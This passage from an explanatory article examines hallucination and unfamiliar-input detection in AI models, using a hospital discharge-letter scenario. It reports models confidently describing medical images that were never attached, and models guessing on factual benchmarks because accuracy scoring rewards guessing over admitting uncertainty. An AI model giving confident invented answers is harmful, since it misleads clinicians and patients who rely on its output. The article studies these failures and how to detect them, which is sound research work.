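The definition's treatment of uncertainty is also a problem. When the team added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the unrecoverable share fell from 36% to 4%, and the share labelled as uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Under their definition, these questions no longer count as hallucinations, but a doctor who asked without that instruction could still have received a confident false answer. For safety purposes, it makes more sense to judge each output as the user sees it. The change in labels is still encouraging, because it suggests that one added sentence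 can turn many confident errors into admissions of uncertainty.

### Describing a scan that nobody attached

A model that describes a missing image is a test case for all these definitions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions that testers commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The paper is a preprint, and Live Science reported in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* that it had not yet been peer reviewed.

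The team call this behaviour a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination, which they define as filling in false details within a real task. In a mirage, the model invents the basis of the task itself. Its answer cannot contradict a source, since there isn't one, but everything in it is unsupported. The answer may still be true. If a model reports no fracture on an X-ray that nobody attached, it will usually be right, because most patients have no fracture. A definition of hallucination would catch this case only if it covered unsupported claims as well as factual errors.

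An invented finding poses the same danger to a doctor who reads it, whichever label researchers use. The separate name is still helpful because an ordinary program can check whether an image file has arrived, although that check would not detect a file that belongs to another patient.

The invented findings were often alarming. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph without supplying any of the images, and made each request 200 times. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most frequent answers, but diseases together were much more common. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The diagnosis changed between repetitions, so many of these errors were unstable and a second sample might have exposed them.

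Accuracy on standard tests does not reveal the problem. When the researchers removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. Patterns in the wording must have given away many of the answers. A hospital's patients don't come with such clues, so a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read their scans.

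When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and that it had to guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested than when it was asked the same questions without the image or those instructions. Developers often use such guessing to find questions that can be answered without the image, so they may have missed some.

The researchers therefore propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, this removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Part of that drop comes from the method, which also removes questions that a model answers correctly by guessing. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

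Invented findings are harder to identify when an image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels a model's answer as mirage-like or not by comparing the answers the model gives with and without the image. This comparison is only an indirect sign, because a model that bases its answer on a normal X-ray and one that ignores the image may both answer "no fracture".

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training penalty. Suppose 90% of training questions about fractures have the answer "no". A model that ignores the image and gives "no" a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of about 0.33, and a perfect reader has a penalty of zero. If 99% of the answers are "no", ignoring the image costs only about 0.06. In general, the best model that ignores the image falls short of the best model that uses it by

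I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer A, given either the question Q alone or both the question and the image V. When the question alone is nearly enough to predict the answer, training does little to make the model use the image. The usual training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises the model for confidently describing them.

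### Why error-free training text still leads to errors

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes a more general argument about pretraining. It shows that even if the training text contains no errors, generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid, so a model that would judge validity poorly must also produce errors.

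Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. An honest "I don't know" counts as valid. To test a judge, draw half of the cases from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and half at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns each text a probability. The rule is to accept a text as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem is then

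error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that falls in E. The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single probability threshold, 1/|E|. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above that threshold and the share of training text above it.

With 1,000 valid texts and 200,000 errors, |V|/|E| is 0.005 and the threshold is 1 in 200,000. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the errors, or 20,000 texts, this adds 0.05 to the misclassification rate, because half of the test cases are errors. The judge accepts these texts because the model generates each of them with a probability above 1 in 200,000, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes.

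Now suppose that 40% of the training text has a probability below the threshold, so the judge wrongly rejects it. This adds 0.20 to the misclassification rate, for a total of 0.25. With δ = 0.03, the model must put at least 37% of its own output below the threshold too. Only 1,000 texts are valid, and below the threshold each has a probability of at most 1 in 200,000, so they can fill at most 0.5% of the output. The remaining 36.5% must be errors. Adding the 10% from above the threshold gives 46.5%, which is what the formula gives directly:

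2 × 0.25 − 0.005 − 0.03 = 0.465

The bound is only this high when valid and false texts are hard to tell apart. With a misclassification rate of 0.02 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls to 0.005. This is consistent with how rarely models misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn.

The argument also depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor would reduce the training penalty, so pretraining tends to push δ towards zero. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is very large because the training text contains much more than that phrase. The theorem still holds for such a model, because the large δ brings the bound down to zero or below.

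Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If N is the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

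The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the floor is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, so the formula sets no floor.

The model may well memorise a fact it saw once, but the singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the model has never seen. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who appear only once, then roughly 20% of new mentions will concern people who don't appear in those 1,000. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers that never appeared in it. One can therefore treat those answers as drawn at random after training,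 so the model can do no better than chance on them. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that comes very close to the lower bound. It memorises every fact it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses at random.

Hallucinations also have causes other than ignorance of rare facts. Language models make mistakes when counting letters because they process tokens instead of letters. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of an older type of model that predicts each word from the two before it. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, since both end in "out of". If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. Invented references to books and articles may have a similar cause, since publications usually appear many times in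 the training text and models still get them wrong.

### How accuracy scores reward guessing

The theorems describe a model after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues explain why hallucinations survive later training by looking at the tests developers use to judge their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 50 points more than one that always abstains, but makes about 950 false statements.

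OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The o4-mini model has higher accuracy but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. If wrong answers do as much harm as in the bisoprolol example, a hospital would strongly prefer the model that abstains.

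Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an answer that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with hallucinations can get 5 or 6. They propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, and their experiment suggests that models abstain more when the stated penalty is higher.

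There is strong evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence on how much they cause hallucinations in released models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on this test, so developers evidently consider other factors too. To measure the effect directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, selecting versions of one by accuracy and versions of the other by a score that penalises errors, and compare how often each hallucinates.

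### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues (2024) use computability theory to argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination. They define the truth as a function that gives the right answer to every possible question, and a hallucination as any model answer that differs from it. To show this, they take any list of models that a program could generate one after another, and number all possible questions. They then define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. If the first three models answer question 3 with 5 mg, 10 mg and 5 mg, the right answer could be 2.5 mg. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong from question 2 onwards, and each later model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

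The proof is valid, but it constructs a truth that the listed models get wrong. It does not show that medicine, or any other real subject, is like that. It also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, who reject the view that hallucination is an inherent defect of language models, count abstentions as valid. By that definition, a model that always abstains never hallucinates, but it would be useless in a hospital. The question then becomes how many useful answers a hospital must give up for each error it avoids.

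Retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, supplies facts that the model never learned. If the discharge system passed the drug chart to the model, the model would no longer have to guess the bisoprolol dose. Xu and colleagues' argument still applies, because the model and its search software together are still a program, and the same construction works against the pair. Retrieval fails when the document is missing, wrong or ignored. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of 14 methods, those that added outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of unrecoverable errors.

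Post-training can break the link between calibration and error. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models that accept images on questions paired with the right image, a blank one and two kinds of wrong image. The target answer for the blank and wrong images was to decline. On 1,000 held-out questions, this training cut the share of such images that led to a mirage from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models no longer described blank images, and most of the remaining mirages came from real images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Training the models to refuse in general, without the altered images, did not work.

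However, the models also declined to answer about some valid images. Across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point, one model declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. At 25%, a radiology department would have to read one in four scans without the model's help. This method can greatly reduce one kind of hallucination, but the best balance between those hallucinations and wrongly declined images depends on the department.

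Even if a model fails on infinitely many questions, those questions may come up too rarely to matter. Suppose a model fails on every question from number 30 onwards, and question i comes up with a probability of 1 in 2ⁱ. The total probability of failure is 1 in 2²⁹, or about 2 in a billion. We therefore can't predict how often a hospital will see a failure from a proof that failures exist. But actual error rates may not be negligible. Kalai and colleagues' bounds, which weight each question by how often it occurs, can be large. The weights also change with the setting, such as from an adult ward to a children's ward.

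It is therefore unproven that every language model must hallucinate at a rate that matters in practice. There is good support for the narrower claim that a model calibrated to its training text will often be wrong when it must answer questions about facts it never saw.

### Measured rates in 2026

Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with default settings. They reported each model's accuracy and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The other columns follow from these two numbers and may be off by a point because of rounding:

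| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers about equally often, but Gemini gave almost twice as many right ones. Claude abstained on a third of the questions and was wrong on nearly half of those it answered. The grading has only three categories and doesn't record whether a wrong answer came with a remark such as "I would guess", so the share of confident errors may be somewhat lower than the share of wrong answers.

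All four companies have released newer models since then, so the table is current only to early 2026. Ahmed and colleagues' mirage rates are from October 2026, but they come from models that researchers can download and retrain, not from these companies' leading products.

SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as the years when the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president, so hallucination rates on everyday questions should be much lower. But a discharge letter contains many statements. If each of 20 statements independently has a 1% chance of being a hallucination, about 18% of letters will contain at least one.

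## Detecting inputs that differ from the training data

An input check can reject records that look unlike the training data, but an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to an error, and a familiar one sometimes does. The discharge system that developers adapted on adult records can produce all four combinations:

| | Right letter | Wrong letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An adult's notes include her dose, and the letter repeats it. | A 78-year-old's notes omit her bisoprolol dose, and the model writes 5 mg instead of 1.25 mg. |
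| **Unfamiliar input** | A two-year-old's notes include her paracetamol dose, and the letter repeats it. | A two-year-old's notes omit the dose, and the model writes the adult one. |

Suppose the hospital discharges 950 adults and 50 children, and the system gets 19 of the adults' letters and 15 of the children's letters wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 50 children and no adults. It would catch the 15 wrong children's letters and send the 35 correct ones to a doctor as well. It would miss the 19 wrong adults' letters because nothing about those patients is unusual, so the hospital also needs a separate check on outputs. The input check is still useful because it can stop errors that the model makes with high confidence, such as the adult dose of paracetamol.

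### Why a high likelihood doesn't mean a familiar input

Many generative models assign each possible input a likelihood, which is a probability for text and a probability density for images, so they seem to have a built-in way to detect unusual inputs. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that developers fit such a model to the training inputs and withhold predictions for new inputs with low likelihood. The rule flags an input x if log p(x) < t, where p(x) is the likelihood and t is a threshold.

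Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this rule can fail badly. They trained Glow, an image model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of things such as dogs, horses and trucks. Then they gave it photos of house numbers from a set called SVHN. They repeated the test with pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. The table gives the average likelihoods in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

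| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so a gap of 1.075 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave a typical house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photo like those it was trained on. A detector using the low-likelihood rule would flag the CIFAR-10 photos before the house-number images.

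Two other types of image model had the same problem, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not fix it. The problem occurred in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photos a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by how much each set of images varies. If two datasets have the same mean, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is approximately

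E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr( H (Σ_q − Σ_p*) )

Here p* is the training distribution, q is the other distribution, and the Σ terms are their covariance matrices, which measure spread. H contains the second derivatives of log p at the shared mean, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In a one-dimensional example, a model with mean 0 and variance 4 fits its training data perfectly, and a second dataset has mean 0 and variance 1. H is then −1/4, and the difference is ½ × (−1/4) × (1 − 4) = 0.375. The second dataset gets the higher average likelihood because its points lie closer to the model's peak.

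House-number photos have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photos but vary less. Moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, and images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. These tests support the formula, although it is an approximation that the team worked out in full only for a simplified version of Glow. A hospital that relied on likelihood alone could find that a blank image from a broken scanner had a higher likelihood than any real scan.

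### Two ways to correct the likelihood

One correction uses the fact that the most probable single outcome may almost never occur. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But only one sequence is all heads, while a vast number have about 600, so nearly every run gives between 550 and 650 heads. The outcomes we can expect to see form what statisticians call the typical set.

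In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose that the house numbers, like the run of 1,000 heads, have a high density but lie outside the typical set. Their test therefore compares the likelihoods of new inputs with those of familiar data and flags values that are too high as well as too low. It detected the unfamiliar images in several cases where the low-likelihood rule had failed, but it would still miss unfamiliar inputs whose likelihoods fell in the normal range.

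The other correction removes the influence of features that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* for identifying bacteria from DNA, which helps doctors diagnose infections such as sepsis. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown, so unfamiliar inputs are routine in this work. The likelihood alone had an AUROC of only 0.626 at ranking unfamiliar sequences as riskier than familiar ones. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely between bacteria but is a poor way to recognise a particular one.

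The team trained a second, "background" model on copies of the training sequences in which they had replaced letters at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. The replacements destroy the patterns that mark particular bacteria but keep much of the general composition. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p is the main model and p₀ is the background model. Suppose a sequence from a known species has a log-likelihood of −330 under the main model and −345 under the background model, so its score is 15. A sequence from a new species has −320 and −322, so its score is 2. The new species has the higher likelihood, but its low score shows that it matches little of what the main model learned beyond general composition. On the DNA data, using the ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, so the detector still ranks about one in four pairs of known and new sequences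 in the wrong order.

The result also depends on how developers alter the copies. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers at different levels of brightness:

| Detector | One-fifth of normal brightness | Normal | 1.8 times normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, blurred copies | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.312 |
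| Likelihood ratio, randomly altered copies | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.457 |
| ROSE, the paper's own method | 0.809 | 0.907 | 0.965 |

With randomly altered copies, the detector ranked a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 photo in 95% of pairs at normal brightness. With blurred copies, it worked well until the images became brighter. A hospital that tested such a detector on one scanner could get worse-than-random results on a new scanner that produces brighter images.

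### Measuring distance with the Mahalanobis formula

An image's likelihood depends on every pixel, including many that have nothing to do with what the image shows. Feature-distance methods use the model's hidden states instead. The developer runs the model on a set of reference inputs, records the hidden states, and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A new input with hidden state z then has the Mahalanobis distance

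D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

This formula measures distance relative to how much the reference inputs vary in each direction. For example, take hidden states of only two numbers, with mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and no correlation. The formula becomes √(a²/4 + b²/1) for a point (a, b):

| Point | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | √(16/4) = 2 |
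| (0, 3) | 3 | √(9/1) = 3 |

The point (4, 0) is farther away than (0, 3) in ordinary distance, but the reference inputs vary a lot along the first axis. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector would accept (4, 0) and flag (0, 3).

The covariance matrix also captures how features vary together. Suppose the features are a child's age and weight, each measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.9. A child who is one standard deviation above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. A child who is one standard deviation below average in age but one above in weight has a distance of about 4.5, although both children are the same ordinary distance from the average. Such a detector could catch an error where a nurse entered a two-year-old's weight as 26 kg instead of 26 pounds, even though neither the age nor the weight is unusual by itself.

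The method needs a set of reference inputs. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) apply scores of this general kind to the tokens a model generates in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. They point out that even if a large language model's training data were available, processing all of it would take too much computation, and a small sample could be biased. A hospital can use its own test records as the reference instead.

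The hospital also needs access to the drafting model's hidden states, which many suppliers don't provide. It could use hidden states from a different model that it runs itself, but these would reveal less about which inputs differ from the drafting model's training data.

### Unfamiliar text in summaries and translations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested feature distance on models that summarise and translate text. They trained a summariser on BBC news articles, then gave it Reddit stories, online conversations and articles from other publishers. In one common failure, the model summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

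The obvious score to try was perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds its own output:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) )

Here x is the article, yₜ is the t-th token of the summary, and T is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Perplexity rises as the model becomes less confident.

For the distance score, the team averaged the hidden states of the final layer over all tokens of the article, or of the summary. They computed μ and Σ from 10,000 BBC examples, and a second pair from 10,000 general web pages. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the difference between the two squared distances:

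RMD(z) = D²_BBC(z) − D²_web(z)

If a text has squared distances of 950 to the BBC examples and 1,000 to the web pages, its score is −50 and it counts as fairly familiar. With distances of 1,100 and 1,000, the score is 100 and the text counts as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for telling BBC articles from four other sources:

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
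|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Distance, article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative distance, article | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity was worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident about them than about BBC articles. One reason may be that stock phrases, such as the copyright notice, are easy to predict word by word, so a model can be very confident in a useless summary.

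Perplexity also predicted quality less well on less familiar text. People rated summaries from 1 to 5, and the team used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each score's ranking matched the ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For perplexity, τ was 0.256 on BBC articles but 0.068 on chat dialogues. Across all the rated summaries, τ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the summary's relative distance, and 0.415 for a combination of the two. If no ratings were tied, a τ of 0.415 would mean that the combined score ranked about 71% of pairs correctly, which is useful but far from reliable.

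Within the BBC articles, the relative distance of the summary had a τ of only 0.053. It is almost useless for identifying good summaries when the inputs are familiar, as we would expect from the four-case table.

Ren and colleagues trained a model to translate between English and French, then tested whether the relative distance of the input could be used to detect unfamiliar texts. It detected medical texts with an AUROC of 0.840 but legal texts with only 0.389. The legal texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data, and the model translated them well, so a detector that flagged them would have scored better on this test but would have withheld good translations.

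These models were small by current standards and used separate networks to read the input and write the output. The team expected the method to work on models such as GPT-3, which use a single network for both, but did not test this.

### Medical images that gain or lose tumours

Some image models can make a serious error on a familiar input because of the mix of images they learned to imitate. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) demonstrated this with models that convert one type of magnetic resonance image (Flair) into another (T1), which could save a patient a second scan.

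CycleGAN trains one network, the generator, to convert images into T1 images, and another, the discriminator, to distinguish converted images from real T1 images. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator mistakes converted images for real ones. If none of the real T1 images contain a tumour, the discriminator can identify a converted image by its tumour, so the generator learns to remove tumours. If all of them contain tumours, the generator learns to add one to an image of a healthy brain.

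To help preserve an image's content during conversion, CycleGAN uses a second generator to convert the image back, and training penalises any difference from the original. But *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, explains that a generator can keep this penalty low by hiding information about the original in the converted image. The second generator can then restore a tumour that no doctor could see in the converted image.

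To measure the effect, Cohen and colleagues used 1,700 image slices, half with tumours. They varied the share of T1 training images that showed tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 steps, and trained three kinds of model at each step. A separate classifier then looked for tumours in the converted versions of 300 images that the models had not seen.

With CycleGAN, the share of converted images that the classifier labelled as having tumours rose with the share of tumour images in the training data. A second kind of model, which learned from matched pairs of Flair and T1 images, gave steadier results, but its pixel errors still changed with that share. A third kind, trained to minimise pixel errors without a discriminator, showed the least bias but failed on tumours when its training data contained none.

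The team deliberately exaggerated the imbalance and used synthetic scans, so the experiment does not show how often such errors occur in hospitals. The classifier was also right only 80% of the time. But the team used the same classifier for every model, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain a trend that follows the mix of training data.

An input detector would not have caught the removed tumours in the CycleGAN tests. Half of the Flair images in training had tumours, so a new one with a tumour would have resembled the training data. Comparing the converted image with real T1 images would not work either, because the generator was trained to make its output match them. The check has to compare the output with the patient's own scan.

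Cohen and colleagues advise against using converted images for diagnosis without tools to verify the conversion, but they don't object to using the images as extra training data for other models. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* suggests adding a training penalty for errors in areas where experts have marked a tumour. This could help with marked tumours but not with diseases that nobody marked.

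### Monitors for robots and vehicles

A robot receives new inputs many times a second and may act on them before a person can check them. Hodge and colleagues divide a robot's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. They want detectors to identify invalid inputs (such as a blurred camera image), uncertainty in the model, and unsafe outputs (such as a dangerous plan). Each can occur without the others. For example, a clear image can still lead to a dangerous plan.

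Unfamiliar inputs are common in robotics because training data are scarce. According to Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, many robot datasets come from a single setup and contain only a few hours of recordings. Nearly every new kitchen will differ from such data. A detector that reacts to different wallpaper would stop the robot constantly, so a useful detector has to find the differences that affect the task.

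One approach uses a language model as the monitor. Other software lists what a self-driving vehicle's cameras see, and the language model judges whether anything in the list could mislead the vehicle. For example, a lorry ahead may be carrying a stop sign to a building site. A detector based on feature distance might accept the image because lorries and stop signs are both familiar, and the driving software might then brake for the sign. A language model may have learned enough about lorries and signs from text to recognise that the sign doesn't apply.

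But such a monitor can hallucinate like any other language model, and it can't recognise a hazard that the vision software left out of the list. It may also be too slow. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in two seconds, so a monitor that needs two seconds to answer is better suited to planning a route than to avoiding a pedestrian.

Other monitors track a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They can use the model's hidden states, or sample several possible movements and measure how much these differ. Developers can train such a monitor on recordings of successful and failed attempts, so that its score rises as an attempt starts to resemble the failures. They can also train it on successes alone, so that it flags anything unlike them. This requires no recordings of dangerous failures, but the monitor is more likely to raise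 an alarm when the robot succeeds in an unusual way.

AUROC alone doesn't show whether either kind of monitor is good enough. If a monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, it produces 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would nearly eliminate these if the checks were independent, but consecutive camera images are almost identical, so false alarms tend to come in runs. The operator also needs to know how early the warning comes, because a monitor could have a perfect AUROC and still detect every failure too late to prevent it, for example by recognising a dropped glass only as it hits the floor.

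### When a detector can be learned at all

The detectors described so far work on some kinds of unfamiliar input and fail on others. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a detector could avoid these failures when trained only on familiar inputs. It defines detection as learnable if the detector's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of training inputs grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

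If the two distributions can overlap, this is generally impossible. Fang and colleagues show that learning requires

inf R_α = (1 − α) inf R_in + α inf R_out

where R_in is the detector's error on familiar inputs, R_out is its error on unfamiliar inputs, α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, R_α is the overall error, and "inf" means the lowest value that any available detector can reach. If the only task is to separate the two kinds of input, the right-hand side is zero. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs. The left-hand side requires one detector to do both.

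For example, suppose both the adult wards and the children's ward treat 16-year-olds, whose records look the same in both and make up 10% of each group. If 20% of all records come from the children's ward, the best detector accepts the 16-year-olds and is wrong on 2% of all records. If 80% come from the children's ward, the best detector flags the 16-year-olds instead. Training a detector only on the adult wards' records provides no information about which situation it will face.

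In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable, however complex the detector. A finite set of examples always leaves gaps. If the training records include weights of 70.1 kg and 70.3 kg, the unfamiliar inputs might all lie at 70.2 kg, and nothing in the training data could rule this out.

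Detection becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Suppose all the adults are at least 18 and all the children are 11 or younger, and the developer knows that the two groups are more than six years apart. The detector can then accept any patient whose age is within six years of some training example. It will never accept a child, and with more examples it will wrongly flag fewer adults. If the adults' ages also span no more than 80 years, 14 six-year bands cover them, so the developer can work out in advance how many examples are enough.

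Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result without a gap when one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have properties like this.

A detection problem may be learnable even if a hospital could not collect enough examples. Ages need only 14 bands, but a hidden state has thousands of dimensions. Splitting each of 4,096 dimensions in half gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ regions, far more than any dataset could fill. For detectors built from a standard neural network, when the distributions don't overlap, another condition that Fang and colleagues identify is a finite number of possible inputs. Digital images meet this condition, but even at the small size used in CIFAR-10, there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images.

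Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Their theory suggests that detection is more feasible when the unfamiliar inputs are clearly different from the training data. This fits the summarisation results, where chat dialogues were much easier to detect than articles from another news publisher. A detector that does well on blank scans may still miss a new disease, so a hospital should list the kinds of unfamiliar input it expects, such as children's records, notes in another language and blank scans, and test the detector on each.

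### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone has decided beforehand how to respond. Hogde and colleagues describe a plan that covers what to do immediately, how to assess the alarm's impact, and how to correct the cause. In the discharge system, the immediate action could be to withhold the draft and tell the doctor why, for instance "this patient is younger than any in the test records". The doctor would then write the letter unaided. Showing the draft with a warning would save time, but the doctor might overlook an error in a letter that reads well.

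A machine cannot always stop safely. A robot arm can usually freeze unless it is holding a patient, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. The car may have to slow down and pull over instead, and the software that controls this manoeuvre must not depend on the component that raised the alarm. Some robots can ask a person for help, if the person has time to respond.

A system can also accept some unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues ranked inputs by combining perplexity with relative distance, and had the system decline those with the worst scores. It declined Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and kept nearly all the CNN and Daily Mail articles until it was declining more than 30% of inputs. A hospital could similarly use two thresholds, with a closer review for moderately unfamiliar records and no draft for the most unfamiliar ones.

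A rise in the number of alarms can also reveal a change in the inputs. If the detector flagged 1% of records during testing, the hospital should expect about 20 alarms in a month with 2,000 patients. If it gets 80, the patients or the record system have probably changed, even if every flagged letter is correct. Staff can then find the common cause, test the drafting model on cases of that kind, and add them to the reference records if the model does well, since adding untested cases would stop the alarms without making the letters safer.

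The hospital must also recompute the detector's mean and covariance whenever the supplier updates the model. An update changes the hidden states, so a detector using the old values could flag patients who resemble the training data or miss those who don't.

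## Detecting hallucinations by comparing repeated answers

An input check accepts an ordinary adult's notes even if they leave out a drug dose, which the model will then have to guess. Having the model write the same line several times can expose the guess. Nearly every draft should repeat a dose that is in the notes, but the drafts may differ if the dose is missing. The patient has only one prescribed dose, so if the drafts disagree about it, at least one must be wrong.

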